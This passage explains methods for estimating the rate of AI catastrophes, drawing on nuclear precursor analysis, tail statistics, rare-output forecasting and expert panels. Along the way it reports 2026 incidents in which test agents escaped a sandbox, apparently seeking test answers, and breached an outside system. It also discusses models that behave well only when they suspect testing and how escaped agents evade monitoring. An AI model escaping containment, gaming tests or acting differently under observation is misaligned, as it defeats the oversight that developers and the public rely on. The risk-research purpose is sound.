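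These disagreements compound because the four factors are multiplied together. If AI raises each factor by 50%, expected damage increases about fivefold. If each factor could rise by anywhere from 0% to 100%, expected damage could be anywhere from unchanged to 16 times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but say that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

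Expected damage also doesn't determine the catastrophe rate. An expected $20 million a year could mean one $1 billion attack every 50 years or 20 attacks a year costing $1 million each, and only the first would involve a catastrophe. Estimating the catastrophe rate requires modeling how often a single attack passes the threshold.

None of this helps with attacks or accidents that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. It proposes a permanent process for moving events out of the last category. One team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each one, so that the people who invent a scenario don't also decide how likely it is. The agency in charge then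 combines the estimates, publishes them and starts again.

Carpenter and colleagues base their process on one used in US terrorism insurance. In 2024, the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the explosive and the wind. In one of the AI scenarios they sketch, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people.

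The insurance precedent covers only half of what Carpenter and colleagues propose. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were mainly asked to estimate losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability for each event, which for an unprecedented AI catastrophe is pure judgement. A detailed scenario makes losses easier to estimate but can make the probability harder. An attack on a specific corner at a specific hour has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of all similar attacks. If two scenarios overlap, adding their probabilities counts some attacks twice.

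Analysts also need a way to estimate how many types of catastrophe they haven't imagined. Two teams could write scenarios independently and compare their lists, as with the two lists of incidents used to estimate under-reporting. If each team produces 20 types of catastrophe and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25, so the teams have probably found most of them. If only 4 appear on both, the estimate is 100, and about two-thirds are still missing. Teams that have read the same papers and novels will tend to imagine the same disasters, which would make the estimated total too low.

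## Extrapolating from near misses and milder events

A risk tree for AI needs a probability at every branch, and most of those probabilities are guesses. Another approach starts from events that have happened and estimates how often similar events would end in catastrophe.

### Adding up near misses

A precursor is a near miss that would have become an accident had further safeguards failed. Its conditional probability is the chance that such an event goes on to become an accident, given how far it has already gone. If n near misses occur in exposure T and their conditional probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the estimated accident rate is

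(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

The sum is the expected number of accidents from those near misses. Suppose ships in a strait nearly collide 50 times a year, and 1 such encounter in 500 ends in a collision. The estimated rate is 0.1 collisions a year, even if none has happened yet.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this method in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. Lewis's review group had recommended such analysis the year before, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it urgent. The law requires plant operators to report failures of safety equipment. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute" because every plant has permanent inspectors and the penalties are severe.

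Analysts screen the reports and run the serious ones through a risk model of the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out two calculations:

- If something has disrupted the plant, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment failures that came with it.
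- If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

The invented reactor loses its normal cooling 0.1 times a year and has two backup pumps, each of which independently fails 1 time in 100. If cooling is lost and the first pump fails, the conditional probability of a meltdown is 1 in 100, because only the second pump is left. If a test instead reveals that one pump has been broken for a month, the chance of losing cooling during that month was about 1 in 120. The other pump would then have had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, so the chance of a meltdown was about 1 in 12,000.

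An event normally counts as a precursor if its conditional probability is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 it is a "significant precursor", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports to Congress. Some plants have a higher threshold for disruptions, to exclude routine shutdowns. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 did not count because its conditional probability was 6 in a million and the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. According to the Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 reports that year. Analysts rejected 141 at the first screening and found nine precursors among the other 24, and an inspection identified a tenth.

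One significant precursor happened at the Catawba plant in February 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm, and one reactor lost grid power. Both emergency diesel generators started, but a breaker failed to close, so one generator could not supply its circuit until operators fixed the problem almost two and a half hours later. Analysts estimated a 2 in 1,000 chance of core damage. They estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance for a set of faults found at Davis-Besse in 2002, where the top of the reactor vessel had deteriorated and the systems for cooling the core after a leak might not have worked properly.

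The first study found 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the core melt rate in WASH-1400. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 0.16 per 1,000. Precursors had become less dangerous, though no less frequent. Sattison attributes this to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures.

### Biases in the sum

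Adding up the conditional probabilities of incidents can count the same risk twice. In 1,000 years, the invented reactor would lose cooling about 100 times, and the first pump would fail in one of those cases. In that case, the probability that the second pump also fails is 1 in 100. Suppose the analyst gives each of the other 99 cases the general probability that both pumps fail, 1 in 10,000. Together these add almost another 1 in 100, so the estimated rate is about 1 in 50,000 a year, twice the true rate of 1 in 100,000. The sum includes the first pump's failures twice, once as an observed event and again as a probability applied to cases in which the pump worked.

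*Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares simple addition with three other estimators on US data from 1990 to 1993 to see how much the upward bias of simple addition matters in practice. Maintenance creates a similar problem. Plant models already allow for the chance that a pump is out of service, so an analyst who enters a known outage has to remove that allowance.

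Omitting events biases the sum downwards. The 1990 report identified 28 precursors and excluded 53 other potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or there was too little information about them. Those 53 added nothing to the total, although some may have been serious.

Hindsight also affects which events count as precursors. *Understanding Accident Precursors* points out that every relief valve that stuck open before Three Mile Island now looks like a precursor to a meltdown. At the time, few engineers would have believed that operators could misread the symptoms and reduce the flow of water to the core, so they would have given those events a much lower conditional probability of a meltdown than analysts do today. Some precursors also go unrecorded, as may have happened when Concordes took off with debris on the runway.

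A large number of precursors can make a risk estimate look more precise than it is. US nuclear plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, but two losses of grid power accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If those two contributed equally and the other 72 shared the rest equally, the risk estimate is only about as precise as one based on five equally dangerous events.

### Twenty invented AI near misses

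Suppose that the five developers in the invented example had 20 near misses in their 15 developer-years, and that each near miss had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.02. Dividing by 15 gives about 0.0013 per developer-year, or one every 150 years across the five developers. The rate per developer-year is about 1/150 of the rule of three's upper bound of 0.2.

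Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed 1 in 1,000:

| Chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe | Catastrophes per developer-year | Average wait with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000013 | 15,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00013 | 1,500 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0013 | 150 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.013 | 15 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | 18 months |

The count of near misses is fairly informative. With 20 events, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 12 to 31, less than a factor of two either way. But the record barely constrains the conditional probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Twenty near misses without a catastrophe rule out only values above about 14%, and 14% would give a catastrophe rate of 0.19, almost the same as the rule of three's bound. Near misses therefore lower the bound only if analysts have other evidence about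 how often such events escalate.

Uncertainty about the conditional probability raises the average estimate. If 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 are equally plausible, the estimated rate is 0.0049, almost four times the figure for 1 in 1,000. Accounting for the 20 harmless outcomes lowers it only to 0.0044. A hierarchical model can include this uncertainty. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) demonstrates one using the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident.

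### What the 2026 incidents can add

Nobody has measured the probability that an AI near miss becomes a catastrophe. When a nuclear plant loses power, analysts know which safeguards remain and have failure records for many of them. The Hugging Face breach is much harder to assess. The agents had already escaped OpenAI's sandbox when their victim stopped them, but they were apparently looking for test answers. To cause a catastrophe, they would have needed both access to something far more dangerous than datasets and a reason to damage or misuse it. No records show how often either condition is met, so one analyst could estimate 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000 without either being clearly wrong.

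The number of harmless incidents only weakly limits the estimated chance that an incident will become a catastrophe. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and those cases were independent, the 95% upper bound on the average chance of catastrophe per incident is just under 4%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 harmless cases. The OpenAI cases also occurred during testing, so they may have been less dangerous than a loss of control in ordinary use.

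Looser categories of incident are even less useful. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports another set of disclosures, but an incident can be unexpected or concerning without coming close to disaster.

The incidents are more informative about individual safeguards. If California's account of the September training run is correct, the incident was detected within minutes but the run continued for another two hours, so a model of such incidents should treat detection and containment as separate steps.

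An investigator with OpenAI's records could count how many of the 80 cases got past each safeguard. If 20 evaded monitoring and 4 of those reached an outside system, the measured probabilities of the first two steps would be 1 in 4 and 1 in 5. The probability that reaching an outside system leads to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss would still depend on judgement.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

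Another method uses the sizes of incidents. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, and frequency falls in a regular way as size increases. If losses from AI incidents followed a similar pattern, researchers could use the frequency of smaller losses to estimate how often losses reach $1 billion.

A common choice is a power law. Above some minimum size x₀, the share of incidents that are at least as large as x is

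(x/x₀)^(−α)

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, incidents at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large losses. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite, and the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones.

Suppose that the five invented developers had 30 incidents costing at least $1 million in their 15 developer-years, or two per developer-year. A $1 billion catastrophe is 1,000 times as large, so its rate is 2 × 1,000^(−α):

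| Tail exponent α | Share of incidents that reach $1 billion | Catastrophes per developer-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 0.016 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 500 | 0.004 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 1 in 7,900 | 0.00025 |

Changing the exponent α by 0.1 doubles or halves the estimate, and thirty incidents cannot determine α nearly that precisely. If the best estimate of α is 1, the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.39. Even if the power law is correct, the corresponding catastrophe rates range from 0.02 down to 0.00014, a factor of about 140.

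Estimating the rate of catastrophes from milder incidents requires assuming a distribution of losses, and that assumption may be wrong. Suppose that 30 incidents in 15 developer-years each cost at least $1 million, and 3 of them cost at least $10 million. A power law with an exponent of 1 fits both counts and predicts 0.03 catastrophes, defined as losses of at least $1 billion, over the same period. An exponential distribution, in which each additional $9 million makes a loss ten times as rare, also fits both counts, but it gives each incident a probability of only about 1 in 10^111 of causing a catastrophe.

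Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, narrows the choice. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows: a power-law tail (Fréchet), a tail that falls off faster, as an exponential does (Gumbel), or a tail with a fixed upper limit (Weibull). Analysts can fit all three with one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions, but only to losses above a sufficiently high threshold. They have to choose that threshold, and a higher one leaves fewer incidents to fit.

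Nuclear precursors show how unstable such a fit can be. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, 26 US events between 1969 and 2005 had a conditional probability of a meltdown above 1 in 1,000, five were above 1 in 100 and three were above 1 in 10. One actual meltdown occurred in that period, at Three Mile Island. If the count kept falling by the same ratio as from 26 to 5 with each tenfold rise in probability, the expected number of meltdowns would be about 0.2. Using the ratio from 5 to 3 instead gives 1.8.

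Missing reports of small incidents can make the estimate too high. If the hypothetical developers disclosed only 10 of their 30 incidents, including all three of the largest, the tail would look heavier than it is, and a power law fitted to the disclosed counts would predict 0.27 catastrophes instead of 0.03. Most of the 2026 incidents can't be placed on the scale at all, because few have a published loss.

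### Forecasting from model tests

Developers can also look for rare dangerous behaviour before a model causes an incident. A typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for predicting what a model will do over many more queries than were tested, even if the dangerous behaviour never appears in the test.

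They use the fact that a language model can answer the same query in many ways. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that the model refuses almost every time can still have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for each test query, then examine how the highest value grows as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the highest probability expected among n queries, they find that roughly

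−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

where b and c are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. This is an application of extreme value theory, with a Gumbel tail.

In a hypothetical example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Ignoring its sign, the base-10 logarithm of the probability halves from 6 to 3. If it halves again with every further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a probability of about 3%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have found nothing.

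Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

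The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. Its estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But how a model answers such questions may not predict what an agent does over hours of work.

In these experiments, the simulated deployment was usually at most 1,000 times as large as the test, and never more than 5,000 times. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend that far, but they have not tested this. They also assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, but attackers change their approach when it fails. Even an accurate forecast would only give the rate of dangerous answers. Converting it into a catastrophe rate requires the probability that someone acts on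 an answer and succeeds, which is another unmeasured conditional probability.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Some behaviours may be too rare to appear in any practical test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem with very small models. They tested methods for estimating how often a model would produce a particular token (a word or fragment of a word) that appeared in response to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each method only 65,536 runs.

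Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, that input counts as a thousandth of a case. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would combine to produce the rare output. In the most successful version of this second approach, Wu and Hilton split each input's set of numbers into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them, turning 65,536 real sets into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

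Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it needs to find at least one input that produces the rare output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

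The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may make a mistake so rarely that no tester ever sees one. An estimate based on the model's internal structure might still reveal the danger. In the Center's example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active together, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10^40, but if the same inputs activate all 20, it is 1 in 100. The Center acknowledges that its methods have not outperformed importance sampling, and that it does not yet know how to build the automatic catastrophe detector they require.

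Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried a different approach in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method, multilevel splitting, divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For instance, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could consist of eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The method keeps the internal states closest to the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats this until some reach the target.

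Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while Wu and Hilton's recombination method tended to overestimate it. Splitting was generally more accurate when Parulekar and Liu penalized over- and underestimates about equally, but the recombination method could do better when they penalized underestimates much more heavily. A developer looking for catastrophic behaviour might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate. These results all come from models with one to four layers and single-token outputs, which are far simpler than an agent that plans and carries out an attack.

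Splitting could also help measure how often near misses escalate. Suppose that agents escape in 1 of every 20 simulated runs. A developer could save those runs at the moment of escape and restart them many times to see how often the agents evade monitoring, then do the same for the next step. If the steps had probabilities of 1 in 20, 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, the full sequence would occur once in 20,000 runs. With 1,000 runs at each step, the developer could expect 50, 50 and 20 successes. The estimate would apply to real incidents only if the simulation was realistic and the agents did not behave differently because they recognized that they were in a simulation.

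### Catastrophes that arise in other ways

All these methods assume that a catastrophe would develop the same way as the smaller events in the data. Many of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 were computer intrusions by agents during testing. A terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon might never trigger a sandbox alarm, and the model could be doing what its user asked. A count of escaped agents would give no warning of such an attack.

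Suppose that, in the invented example, escalating near misses cause 0.0013 catastrophes per developer-year, while deliberate misuse causes another 0.01 with no visible near misses. The true rate is then 0.0113, almost nine times the estimate from near misses. Even at that rate, the chance of no catastrophe in 15 developer-years is 84%, so an analyst probably couldn't detect the error from the clean record.

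Sattison recommends checking whether each notable event fits a path in the existing risk models, because an event that does not fit may show that the models are incomplete. For AI, analysts could also estimate the risk from each route to catastrophe separately and add the results, so that a low estimate for escaped agents is not taken to mean that the risk from weapons or stolen models is also low.

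## Asking experts for the rate of something never observed

Risk trees and near-miss calculations both need numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that an escaped AI agent goes on to cause a catastrophe. Analysts have to get those numbers from experts, and structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining, testing and combining their probability judgments.

### How often a reactor's cooling pipes break

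US rules require every nuclear plant to have emergency cooling that could cope with a sudden, complete break of its largest cooling pipe. Engineers think such a break is extremely unlikely, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was considering whether to base the rules on a smaller one. The choice depended on how often breaks of each size happen. The NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008) describes how a panel of experts estimated those frequencies.

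No main cooling pipe had ever broken badly enough to cause such an accident, although thinner tubes in steam generators had. Engineers could extrapolate from cracks and small leaks, but there were few of these, and plants differed in materials, stresses and inspections. They could also simulate how cracks grow, but small changes in the assumptions greatly changed the results.

The NRC first tried the method on its own staff and learned that people misunderstood a questionnaire when they filled it in alone. For the real panel, it listed 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12. The 12 included European regulators, employees of reactor companies and independent researchers, all with at least 25 years of relevant experience.

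A few panellists calculated frequencies for some precisely defined cases, such as one kind of cracking in one main pipe. Every panellist then compared other parts of a plant with these cases, instead of naming a frequency outright. In an example from the study, a panellist judges that a secondary cooling system is 100 times as likely as the main pipe to cause a small leak, but only 5 times as likely to cause a very large one. If the main pipe caused a small leak once every million years, the secondary system would cause one every 10,000 years. Adding up the frequencies for the important parts gives a frequency for the whole plant.

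For each ratio, the panellists gave a middle value and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value was below the range and a 5% chance that it was above. Interviewers spent a day with each panellist. The panellists later met to compare results and reasons, and could then change their answers. They left out earthquakes, stuck valves and plants that deliberately break safety rules, so their frequencies don't cover every way of losing coolant.

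Before the interviews, the panellists and some NRC staff practised on questions with known answers, such as how many in every 1,000 American men aged 65 or over had diabetes. Their ranges should have contained the true answer 90% of the time, but only 206 of 299 (69%) did. They did better with ratios (71%) than with rates (61%), which supported the decision to ask for ratios.

The ranges people give are usually too narrow, so Tregoning and colleagues widened those of the panellists who seemed most confident. This raised the average frequencies modestly. They also tried widening everyone's ranges, but thought some of the increases were too large to be credible.

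### Two ways to average a panel

Each panellist's answers produced a separate set of frequencies. Tregoning and colleagues combined them using the geometric mean (for n estimates, the nth root of their product). The ordinary, arithmetic mean gives much higher results. The table compares the two for boiling-water reactors, one of the two main US designs:

| Breaks at least this wide | Geometric mean, per reactor-year | Arithmetic mean, per reactor-year | Ratio |
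|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 inches | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 700 | 2 |
| 1.9 inches | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 2,400 | 3 |
| 3.25 inches | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 12 |
| 7 inches | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 3,800 | 36 |
| 18 inches | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 180,000 | 4 |
| 41 inches | 1 in 160 million | 1 in 18 million | 9 |

Most of the gap at 7 inches comes from one panellist, who thought that cracks in certain large pipes would lead straight to a large break and gave a frequency about 100 times the others'. Similarly, if nine experts estimate 1 in 100,000 and a tenth estimates 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 9,000 and the geometric mean is about 1 in 63,000.

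Low outliers have a similar effect on the geometric mean. For the widest breaks, two panellists gave frequencies about 100 times lower than the rest, which pulled the geometric mean down to about a fifth of the panel's median.

Even with the geometric mean, the combined estimates are very uncertain. For breaks of at least 7 inches, the 90% range runs from one break in 12 million reactor-years to one in 34,000. The NRC could check only the estimate for the smallest breaks against experience. These had occurred in boiling-water reactors about once in 1,800 reactor-years, close to the panel's estimate of once in 1,500. The test was weak because many panellists had started from that same operating record.

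In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, Brothers (2005) considered the procedure sound and defended the geometric mean, arguing that one outlier should not decide a group's answer. He was less sure about widening the ranges, because experts who do badly on public health questions may still judge their own subject well, and asking for ratios may already have reduced their overconfidence. He also thought more discussion might have made the panel's answers more consistent.

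His defence of the geometric mean works if the aim is to describe typical opinion. But a regulator may need the expected number of accidents. If ten experts are equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, including the outlier. Lewis's review group had criticized WASH-1400 for using a geometric mean in its control rod estimate. But with an arithmetic mean, one careless expert can determine the answer. The NRC did not recommend either set of frequencies for every purpose, and its staff looked at the full range of results when they proposed a smaller break for the rules.

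### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

An analyst can give more weight to the answers of more reliable experts. Roger Cooke's classical model does this by testing the experts on "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains the model and reviews 45 panels that used it, on subjects from volcanoes to office rents.

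For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If there are N questions, s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fall in each interval and p₁ to p₄ are the stated probabilities, the analyst calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

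This number grows as the shares get further from the stated probabilities. The calibration score is the approximate probability, taken from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a number at least as large by chance.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, all ten true answers fall inside the 90% range, five below the median and five above it. The formula gives 2.1, which corresponds to a calibration score of 0.55. The second expert is overconfident. Four true answers fall inside the range, three below it and three above it. The formula gives 15, which corresponds to a score of 0.002.

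The model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does. Even if the second expert's information score were three times the first's, the first would get about 100 times the weight.

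In 27 of the 45 panels, the weighted combination scored better than both the best single expert and a combination with equal weights. In another 15, it gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights did best in only one panel. However, these scores come from the same seed questions that set the weights, which favours the weighted combination. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge this and leave open whether differences between experts persist on other questions.

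There are two reasons to doubt that the advantage is as large as it looks:

- Luck affects the weights. Even with plenty of seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts take the test, there is a 1 in 5 chance that one scores more than five times as high as the other.
- The choice of questions matters. In the panel on office rents, Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 seed questions one at a time. In eight cases, the combined forecast changed about as much as the experts differed from one another.

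Equal weights avoid both problems but give a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Other methods try to improve the answers before averaging them. In the Delphi method, experts see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their estimates over several rounds, often towards agreement. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them privately. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree, because their final estimates are averaged. These methods can be combined with seed questions, since discussion does not show whose judgement is better.

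### Why rare events are hard to use as a test

Seed questions work well for quantities, such as a rent or the failure rate of a valve, because every answer helps show how accurate the expert is, but yes-or-no questions about rare events reveal very little. Suppose one expert gives each of ten unlikely accidents a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives each 1 in 100,000. Almost certainly, none of the accidents will happen, and that outcome would favour the second expert by a factor of only 1.01. It would take about 3,000 independent questions without an accident to favour the second expert by a factor of 20.

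A panel of AI experts could answer seed questions about quantities, such as the share of staged escapes that a developer's monitoring caught last year. These would test whether the experts set sensible ranges on a related subject, but not whether someone who predicts monitoring failures well can also judge how often an escape kills 50 people.

Cooke and Goossens say that this kind of elicitation suits a problem only if related measurements exist. Where there are no relevant seed questions, they advise analysts to settle for a survey of expert opinion or a panel that represents the interested parties. For AI catastrophes, that suggests weighting experts by their performance on the early steps of a risk tree, where test results exist, and reporting the spread of opinion on the last steps.

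### Turning a panel's answers into a prior

To combine expert judgment with a record, an analyst needs a probability distribution that matches what the experts said. In the invented example of five developers and 15 developer-years, suppose a panel gives the catastrophe rate a mean of 0.02 per developer-year and a 95th percentile of about 0.077. The ratio of a gamma distribution's 95th percentile to its mean depends only on a. Here the ratio is about 3.84, which an a of 0.5 gives. The mean is a/b, so b is 0.5/0.02, or 25. The gamma–Poisson update then gives:

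| | Distribution | Mean rate | 95th percentile | Chance of at least one next year (five developers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the record | Gamma(0.5, 25) | 0.02 | 0.077 | 9% |
| After 15 developer-years, no catastrophe | Gamma(0.5, 40) | 0.0125 | 0.048 | 6% |
| After 15 developer-years, one catastrophe | Gamma(1.5, 40) | 0.0375 | 0.098 | 16% |

This prior counts as 25 developer-years of exposure, so the panel's opinion carries more weight than the 15 developer-years of data. The update is also valid only if the experts had not already considered that record. If they chose 0.02 partly because nothing had gone wrong in those 15 developer-years, the calculation uses the same evidence twice.

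As with the contrast-agent prior, a mean and an upper limit may not be enough to determine the experts' distribution. Gamma(0.03, 1.5) has almost exactly the same mean and 95th percentile as Gamma(0.5, 25), but observing one catastrophe instead of none would make its mean 34 times as high. Asking the experts for a median as well would distinguish the two, because the median is about 0.009 for Gamma(0.5, 25) and less than one in 20 billion for Gamma(0.03, 1.5).

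Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood (2008), in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, fitted gamma distributions to the NRC panel's results by matching each mean and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. They then compared the results with 574.5 years of boiling-water reactor operation without a small pipe-break accident. The panel's rate for such accidents was 0.00041 per year of operation, while a Jeffreys prior updated only on the clean record gave 0.00087. The record could not show which rate was closer to the true one, since the chance of seeing no accidents in that time was 79% at the panel's rate and 61% at the other.

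When experts disagree strongly, it can be better to keep their priors separate than to merge them, because the analyst can then use the record to judge which expert was closer. Suppose the panel's mean of 0.02 is the geometric mean of an optimist's 0.002 and a pessimist's 0.2, with priors of Gamma(0.5, 250) and Gamma(0.5, 2.5). An analyst who gives each a 50% weight starts with an average of 0.101. Fifteen developer-years without a catastrophe reduce the pessimist's weight to 28% and the average to 0.009, which is below the 0.0125 in the table. One catastrophe in the same period would have raised the pessimist's weight to 85% and left the average at 0.074, twice the figure in the table.

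### Panels on AI risk

The AI studies closest to the NRC's method ask experts what a benchmark score means for real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have already got into a large company's systems create and install malware. The pilot used five exercises from the hacking benchmark Cybench, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes for the easiest to five and a half hours for the hardest. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder.

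The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The two-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol. Each 15-minute exercise had seven and a half minutes for a private estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for a revised estimate. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. On average, they put the chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Murray and colleagues reported large disagreements and presented the pilot as a test of the method. These estimates are weak evidence because the panel was small and had minutes for each judgement, while the NRC's panellists had months. The 25% baseline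 may also have lowered the estimates. The NRC had warned its own panel about this bias, in which people start from a given figure and adjust too little.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) counts a task as the hardest a model can solve if the model succeeds at it more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. Early models on Cybench mostly fitted this pattern. A model that solved some hard tasks but failed easier ones would have no clear place on the scale.

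SaferAI's later study of nine types of cyberattack was more demanding. For one ransomware scenario, with ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, each expert answered 50 questions. For each question, experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. Letting experts state their own confidence is supposed to make them less overconfident than requiring everyone to give a 90% range. To shorten the exercise, Murray and colleagues skipped steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

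Other panels have estimated the chance of disaster directly. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 remained far apart:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
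|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Extinction is much less likely than a catastrophe of the size defined in SB 53, so these figures cannot be used directly as a prior for the running example. They can serve only as a lower bound, because any event that caused extinction would also count as a catastrophe.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

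The tournament figures come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which calls the tournament the best exercise of its kind but rejects its numbers. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, and the tournament's participants explained theirs with speculation that anyone might offer.

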